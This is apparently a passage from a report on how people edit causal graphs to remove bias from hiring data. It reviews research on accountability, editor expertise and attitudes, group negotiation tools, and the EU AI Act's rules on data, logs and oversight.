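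Accountability was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain their decisions. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, cared about accuracy, and was more interested in how people decided than in the result. The audience's views had to be unknown, because people who knew them tended to move towards them. People who learned of the review after committing themselves tended to defend their decisions.

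For bias editing, this suggests telling editors, before they open the graph, that their edits will be reviewed, and asking them why they kept or cut each path. A reviewer known to want a small gap is a problem, because an editor can please them by deleting a legitimate path. The literature review behind this suggestion is narrative and has no combined effect size, so it can't show how much improvement to expect.

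Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. The researchers told some of them that they would have to account for their overall performance, others for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for narrower parts of the task such as response time. A control group didn't have to account for anything. Students who answered for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions.

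In an earlier experiment by the same group, however, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

The flight tasks had right answers, and participants could find them by checking other instruments. An editor's work can be checked in a similar way for some mistakes, such as overlooking a path that the tool would have listed, but not for whether a path is fair. The students' results do suggest that what an editor has to answer for matters. An employer who asks only how quickly the gap closed shouldn't expect that to make the editor judge paths more carefully.

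*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) followed 444 hospital employees whom a monitoring system had flagged for opening patient records without authorisation. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them and sent nothing to the other 225. Of those warned, 4 (2%) opened records without authorisation again, compared with 90 (40%) of the others.

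The trial was not randomised, and Culbertson ran a company that sells this kind of monitoring software, but the difference is very large. The system had logged both groups. Logging alone did not stop two fifths of the unwarned employees, while the warning showed people that someone had read the log.

Much less of this applies to bias editing than one would expect from the numbers. Hospital staff know they may not browse patient records without a work reason, and software can detect many breaches, but no software can detect that an editor kept an unfair path in bad faith. Prompt warnings might work for breaches of procedure, such as exporting a dataset before the approver has signed it off or confirming thirty paths in ten seconds.

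None of these studies involved people editing data for bias. Researchers could test this directly by giving editors the same invented dataset, telling half of them beforehand that a reviewer will question their reasons, and counting how many of the unfair causal paths planted in it each group leaves in.

### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system. An employer that trains and uses its own hiring model is therefore both a provider and a deployer. The employer answers to the regulator when an employee edits the data, because the employee normally has neither role, but it can still discipline the employee.

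The rules discussed here apply to high-risk systems, which include those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these rules, which were due to apply from 2 August. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. As of December 2026, the duties on data, logs and human oversight are not yet binding.

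A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private employer could train a hiring model on a badly edited dataset in 2027 and never have to meet the Act's data rules for that model, as long as it didn't change the design.

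Article 10 comes closest to covering bias editing. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which includes the 2026 amendments, providers must have suitable practices for preparing their data and for stating what the data should measure and represent. They must also examine datasets for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, harm health or safety, or damage fundamental rights, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Deleting an unfair edge from a causal graph could be such a measure, and the graph is one way to state assumptions about what the data should measure and represent.

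Article 10 does not specify which paths are unfair. It also requires datasets to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. In the corrected hiring data, at least 254 men who studied computer science are listed with a different major. A regulator could ask whether those rows still meet the requirement, and the article has no rule for weighing accuracy about individuals against a smaller gap between groups.

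### Sensitive data and the problem of deletion

To correct racial bias, an editor needs data on race, which EU law protects as a special category. *Article 4a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lists health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation among these categories, but not gender. The Omnibus added the article to replace a narrower permission in Article 10. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data to correct bias where strictly necessary. The article extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but does not require a search for bias in those cases. The permission already applies, so providers can begin correcting their data before the duty to correct it takes effect.

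Under this permission, the organisation must restrict and document access, and must record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not have been enough. That record covers why the editor needed to see race, but it doesn't have to cover why the editor deleted one edge and kept another.

Two further conditions make the edits hard to verify. Other parties are not allowed to access the sensitive data, which seems to exclude an outside auditor. The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A reviewer trying to rebuild the corrected dataset a year later may find that the race column no longer exists. An employer might argue that correction continues for as long as it monitors the model, but the text doesn't clearly support keeping the data in case somebody complains.

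The safest course is probably to have an internal reviewer rerun the edits before the deletion date and record the result. The log can keep the graph, the settings, the reasons and the rates for each group, since none of these needs to contain an individual's race. For gender alone, ordinary data protection rules apply, and a company may be able to justify keeping the file longer.

### Logs of use and records of edits

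The Act's rules on logs mostly concern automatic records of system events rather than recorded edits. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that a high-risk system can record events throughout its lifetime, to help people monitor it and identify risks or substantial modifications. Providers, under *Article 19* (activemind.legal), and deployers, under *Article 26* (European Commission), must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

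These logs might record that the model scored the applicant on 3 June and recommended rejection, but they would not record that an editor had kept the path through college major before training. The record of that choice falls under Article 10's data rules and Article 11's technical documentation requirements.

| | Log of the system in use | Record of data edits |
|---|---|---|
| Typical event | The model scores an applicant | An editor deletes an edge |
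| Main articles | 12, 19 and 26 | 10 and 11 |
| Who must keep it | Provider and deployer | Provider |
| Form | Automatic record of events | Description in the technical documentation |
| Minimum time | Six months | Ten years after the system reaches the market or enters service |

The documentation must describe the training data, including where they came from and how the provider labelled and cleaned them. appliedAI Institute's *Data and Data Governance* interprets Article 10 as calling for developers to track preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and filling in missing values. By the same reasoning, they should also track edge deletions, which can rewrite whole columns. But the Act doesn't require a reason for each edge changed or left alone, and smaller companies may submit simplified documentation.

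An employer can connect the two kinds of record by storing the model version with each decision and the dataset version with each model. Someone handling a complaint could then trace a rejection in June back to the edit behind it.

The human oversight required by Article 14 also takes place after the edit. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use and remain aware of automation bias. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary skills. These rules cover a recruiter who can override the hiring model but not the editor who corrected its training data, though the editor may also trust a draft graph too much. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the division of duties even for the recruiter, because only the provider has a duty to address automation bias, while some of its causes, such as workload, are the deployer's responsibility.

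Other provisions apply to the tool maker and the employer. Under Article 25, a company that supplies tools used in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider will get. The Omnibus makes it possible to fine companies that breach this duty. Software for correcting training data arguably counts as such a tool, but the duty doesn't cover tools released under a free and open-source licence. An employer that buys a hiring model and retrains it on data it has edited may become the provider if the change is a substantial modification. The original provider must then normally give the employer technical documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes.

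The Act also lets bodies that enforce equality law ask the authority that supervises the market to obtain documentation kept under the Act for them. An employer that keeps its edit log separately from the required documentation may argue that the log falls outside this power.

### Standards for logging

Technical standards are meant to turn these duties into specifications, and the EU cited their delay as one reason for the postponement. The main standard for logs is ISO/IEC 24970, whose draft sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, 2025). Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still open for comment. iTeh Standards lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European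 version of ISO/IEC 24970.

Both serve the logging duty in Article 12, so they are unlikely to specify what an editor should record about a causal graph. The standards for datasets are separate. AESIA's *Data and data governance guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI regulator, refers to the international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality and a planned European standard on dataset quality and governance. An employer that wants editors to give a reason for every path will probably have to write that requirement itself.

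## Choosing who edits

If logs and the threat of blame don't reliably restrain an editor, much depends on who the editor is. Ghai and Mueller "recommend choosing the user responsibly" but give no criteria. An organisation might look for expertise, a particular demographic background or egalitarian attitudes. It could also appoint several people and hope that their biases cancel out.

### Expertise

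People who work in hiring are an obvious choice to correct hiring data. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 human resources (HR) employees with 35 job seekers, all using FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies to different groups. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency. The dashboard scores each group on four fairness measures and combines these into an overall score. A separate page shows a causal graph.

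Each participant picked an attribute, such as gender, and named the group that fared worst. Forty-two of the 70 named the right group. Only four named a wrong one, while most of the others gave a vague answer or named the attribute instead of a group. HR employees did no better than job seekers. Neither years of HR experience nor scores on a test of how well participants understood the dashboard made a difference. People who spent longer on the task did better, and the successful participants were somewhat younger.

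The dashboard displays the worst-scoring groups prominently, so people could answer correctly without knowing what the scores meant. Many apparently did, since the median test score was 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards. Confidence was a poor guide to understanding, with a correlation of only 0.26 with the test score, compared with 0.51 with prior familiarity with fairness measures. An employer who picks the person most comfortable with the vocabulary may pick someone who misreads the dashboard.

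Few people used the causal graph, the part of FairAware closest to D-BIAS. The causal page was meant to help people find which other attributes might explain a bias, but only ten of the 70 opened it when given that task. Of the seven people who called it the most helpful page, only two had used it for that task, and two others misread the graph in the test. Usage logs of clicks, hovers and page visits did not predict understanding either, perhaps because people hover over an explanation whether they are curious or lost.

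The study was a single online session with invented data and nothing at stake, and participants spent about 17 minutes on the tasks. With groups of 35, it would usually detect only differences of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed a smaller advantage for HR employees. The tasks tested whether people could read a dashboard. None required them to judge whether a job needs a computer science degree, which is where HR experience should help most. An organisation still has good reason to want an editor who knows the field, but it shouldn't assume that the editor can read the graph.

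### Demographic group

Some people expect women or members of minorities to leave less bias in a system. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Biased Programmers?* with about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them students at a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from the kind of details found on a job application. The programs made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers had. The researchers also changed a person's gender in the data, and nothing else, to check whether the prediction changed.

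One group of engineers received representative training data, and the other three received a biased sample. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe this sample as skewed against women in a registered plan also titled *Biased Programmers?*. Of the three groups with biased data, one received no help, one received a reminder that the data might be biased, and one received the reminder plus a plain-language guide to correcting the problem.

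The biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minorities, or people who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased code. Small differences remain possible, particularly by race, because only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino.

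The engineers' backgrounds affected which mistakes they made. Two men were more likely than a man and a woman to make the same errors, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair removed more error. This is a reason to want a mixed team, but it doesn't make any one member a safer choice. The headline of VentureBeat's *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias* suggests otherwise, but the article reports that individuals were about equally biased.

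The engineers earned grades or bonuses for accurate predictions about a representative population, so prejudice lowered their reward. An editor who judges whether a path is fair has no accuracy score to aim for. Personal values may therefore matter more in graph editing than they did in this experiment.

### Attitudes

Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, studied those values in 263 programmers in the United States. Each programmer read one of two short texts. One presented programming as a technical job and bias as other people's responsibility, while the other presented bias as a responsibility that programmers shared. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they intended to correct bias in AI. They also answered questions about whether society should try to make groups more equal, and the researchers split them at the median score.

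| Opposition to equalising groups | Read that the job is technical | Read that they share responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 5.61 | 5.70 |
| Higher | 3.71 | 5.02 |

Programmers who were more opposed to equality had weaker intentions to correct bias, and their intentions differed greatly depending on which text they read. Since everyone read one of the two texts, the experiment can't show whether the message about responsibility strengthened their intentions or the other message weakened them. Participants also answered straight after reading a text that made the favoured answer obvious, and nobody had to correct any bias.

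Screening out people with anti-egalitarian views might remove editors who seem more likely to leave unfair edges alone, but it wouldn't ensure that the remaining editors judge well which paths are unfair. Someone keen to correct bias may delete a path that the job requires. Telling every editor that they share responsibility is cheaper than screening and doesn't involve testing anyone's opinions.

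An employer could probably also get more deletions, or fewer, by screening editors for their politics. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) asked 329 people in the United States how fair it was to use each of eight facts about a defendant in bail decisions. Respondents' average ratings varied significantly with their political views, but not with their age, education, gender or race. The estimated difference between the most liberal and the most conservative respondents was about one point on a seven-point scale. All the political groups ranked the facts in much the same order, but conservatives were more willing to accept the use of most of them.

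### When careful people disagree

People who do the same job with the same tool may still edit differently. The seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer all saw the loan model's low score for applicants with almost no debt. According to Wang and colleagues, five of them found the pattern plausible, but two of those five raised the score anyway. Another kept it and only smoothed out small bumps that looked like noise. A bank that employed only one of these people would have seen one answer and might not have realised that others were reasonable.

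Members of the public disagree about what information to use in bail decisions, as well as about loan curves. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), an earlier survey led by Grgić-Hlača, covered ten kinds of information that the COMPAS questionnaire collects about defendants. The table shows how 196 online workers judged the use of six of them in bail decisions.

| Information about the defendant | Unfair to use | Neutral | Fair to use |
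|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 3% | 3% | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 3% | 3% | 94% |
| Personality | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 51% | 9% | 40% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 67% | 7% | 26% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 71% | 8% | 21% |

Respondents disagreed most about causes. Their agreement with one another on whether membership of a protected group could cause a given characteristic was below 0.2, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). An editor has to answer that question for every edge that leads out of race or gender. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) therefore warns that it would be difficult to get people to agree on a single causal graph.

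Better evidence might help resolve some of these disputes, because people seem to reason in similar ways from different beliefs about the facts. A simple statistical model correctly predicted 88% of people's verdicts from their views on eight properties of the information, such as its relevance and reliability. Always guessing "fair" would have been right 57% of the time.

In the same model, people's verdicts had no significant relationship with whether they thought group membership caused the characteristic, after controlling for the other properties. This is a concern when recruiting lay editors, because an editor who judges an indirect path has to consider that causal link. People without training may judge whether a variable is relevant and give little thought to how gender or race affected it.

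### Negotiating a correction in FairPlay

*FAIRPLAY* (Behzad, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which Mueller also worked on, turns D-BIAS into a game in which up to five people negotiate over a causal graph. Each player takes a role and specifies which kinds of candidate they want hired. Players take turns strengthening or weakening edges, and after each turn the tool generates a new dataset and shows how many people in each group got the job. The game ends when every player accepts the result at the end of a round.

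Four groups of five played the game using the invented hiring data, in the roles of hiring agency, employer, manager, co-workers and union representative. Students and university employees played the first three games with preset preferences. The fourth group had work experience relevant to their roles and chose their own preferences. All four groups reached agreement, after five, two, three and three rounds. Each game took 60 to 90 minutes.

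The agreements lowered accuracy from 76% to 69% in one group and to 63% in the other three. Ghai and Mueller removed most of the gender gap from the same data while accuracy stayed at 77%. About 22% of the candidates got the job, so a program that handed out the same number of jobs at random would be right about 66% of the time (0.22² + 0.78²).

The players had weakened nearly every edge by the end of the first round. Weakening them all may be an easy compromise when five people object to different things, but it also removes legitimate influences on hiring. The players couldn't see the damage because the game hides accuracy and the standard fairness measures.

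Unanimity is also weak evidence that a correction is right. The four groups finished with different edge weights, so the result depended on which five people took part. None of the players had anything to lose, and Behzad and colleagues accept that real stakeholders might be less willing to compromise. Players also can't add or reverse edges, so negotiation can't correct an edge that the original graph omits or points the wrong way.

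A more serious problem is that the manager's preset preferences favoured candidates who were male and white. FairPlay treats all players as equals and lets any of them prolong the game, so a discriminatory preference is negotiated like any other. An organisation could avoid this by deleting the direct edges from gender and race before play begins, so that only the indirect paths are negotiable. It should also add a player for job applicants, who had no role in the game.

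### Arrangements with several editors

Organisations can also divide the work without asking people to negotiate. Each arrangement has drawbacks, and a bias that everyone shares can remain under any of them.

| Arrangement | Main cost | How a shared bias can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Independent edits | Two people do the whole job and someone has to settle their differences | Both overlook the same path |
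| Second approver | One extra reader | The approver accepts the editor's assumptions |
| Voting | Several people's time for every decision | The majority outvotes whoever noticed the harm |
| Including affected people | Recruitment, payment and explanation | The organisation chooses who takes part and which graph they see |

The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues supports independent work by people who make different mistakes. If two people's errors each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

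σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging two people's estimates reduces the variance by only 10% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.8, and by 40% when it is 0.2. But if both people overestimate women's scores by five points, their average does too, whatever the value of ρ.

Averaging works less well for edits than for predictions. If one editor deletes an edge and another keeps it, the average slider setting is −50%, which can leave the correlation unchanged under the published D-BIAS formula. It would be safer to train a model on each editor's dataset and average the predictions, or to treat the disagreement as a reason to investigate the path.

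Two editors' oversights also need to be independent. Suppose each editor misses 30% of the unfair paths. If their oversights are unrelated, the pair misses only 9%. If anyone with their training would miss the same 20% of the paths, the pair still misses about 21%. Editors who start from the same draft graph, or accept suggestions from the same language model, are likely to share oversights. Giving them different drafts would help.

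Having a second person approve the edits takes less work than having two people edit independently, but the approver usually sees the editor's answer before forming an opinion, which makes agreement more likely. The organisation could hide the editor's decisions on a few important paths until the approver has judged them. This would provide some of the benefit of independent editing without doubling the work.

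Voting can produce a result that most voters reject. Suppose three editors consider the path from gender to major to job. One thinks gender should not affect the choice of major, another thinks the job doesn't need the major, and the third considers the whole path fair.

| | Is the path unfair? | Delete gender → major? | Delete major → job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Editor B | Yes | No | Yes |
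| Editor C | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

If the three editors vote on each edge separately, they keep the whole path, even though two of them consider the path unfair. They should vote on the path first and then decide where to cut it.

Small panels are also unreliable when opinion is divided. In the survey of online workers, 67% thought it unfair to use the criminal records of a defendant's family and friends, and 26% thought it fair. If an organisation drew five people at random from those with an opinion, the panel would vote "fair" about one time in seven. For the use of personality, the two outcomes would be nearly equally likely.

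Affected people may notice harms that specialists miss. In the survey of 329 people by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, those who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points less fair than others did. Working in law or having studied it made no significant difference, though only about 25 respondents had done either. People with direct experience are hard to find. Fewer than 15% of the sample had attended a bail hearing, even though the researchers had tried to recruit people with experience of prison, crime or jury service.

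Including affected people would probably also change the goal of the correction. Participants in *I think this is fair* (2025) chose different fairness measures for different attributes, and many preferred measures of fairness to individuals that AI experts seem to use less often. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* notes that people without AI expertise seem to struggle to create their own measures. Job seekers understood FairAware as well as HR employees did, but 16 of them reported feeling overwhelmed, compared with two HR employees.

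Affected people can influence the edits without operating the sliders themselves. An organisation could ask them in plain language whether, for example, an applicant's degree subject should count towards a particular job. A trained editor could then make the change and explain in the log any decision that goes against their answer.

### Comprehension checks

Verheyden and colleagues suggest inserting short questions into the tool to test whether users understand it. A question might ask whether the overall fairness score would rise or fall if one group's result got worse. They would also give more weight, when a group sets policy, to people who have shown that they understand the measures.

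Even specialists can interpret these measures backwards. Verheyden and colleagues give the belief that a high impact ratio means an algorithm is fair as an example of a misunderstanding, but that belief is correct by their own definition. The ratio divides a group's rate of favourable results by the rate for the most favoured group, so a low ratio is a sign of possible discrimination.

The case for weighting people's views by their test scores is weak. In FairAware, understanding did not predict who found the worst-treated group, and Verheyden and colleagues did not test whether weighted groups make better decisions. Weighting would also reduce the influence of people who struggle with numbers but have first-hand knowledge of the harm. People who answer a question wrong should instead get an explanation before they continue.

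For D-BIAS, a check could use questions whose answers follow from how the tool works:

- If you delete the edge from gender to marital status, will a model trained on the new data stop favouring married people? (No, because the edge from marital status to income remains.)
- Does deleting an edge in the refining stage change the dataset? (No, it changes only the graph.)
- Does a gap of four points on the bar chart show which group is ahead? (No, the chart shows only the size of the gap.)

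The results from Cowgill and colleagues suggest that such checks could be worthwhile, because giving editors a manual or a reminder is not enough. Their technical guide reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most engineers didn't follow the advice, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who received only a reminder. The reminder improved accuracy mainly by making predictions less erratic and had little effect on bias.

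Editors also need time. In FairAware, people who spent longer on the task tended to be more successful, perhaps partly because more careful people took longer. Verheyden and colleagues recommend treating the result of a single session as preliminary.

### Conflicts of interest

An editor who understands the tool may still have a reason to misuse it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a study in which online workers considered an algorithm less fair when it denied them a qualification. In their own survey, however, people's age, gender and race did not significantly affect whether they thought it fair to use that attribute. A personal stake in the result is therefore a better reason to exclude someone than membership of an affected group, and an employer has no good reason to keep women from judging causal paths that begin with gender.

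Many of the people best placed to edit a model have a stake in the result. A data scientist may earn a bonus for the model's accuracy, and a correction could lower that accuracy. At one participant's company in the GAM Changer study, a legal compliance team decided which variables a model could use. This takes the decision away from the people who built the model, but compliance staff have their own interest in avoiding liability.

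Editors and approvers should declare such interests before they see the graph, and the log should record those declarations. A conflict need not exclude someone from the whole process. Hiring managers whose past decisions are in the data can explain those decisions, but someone else should decide whether to delete the edge from gender to job.
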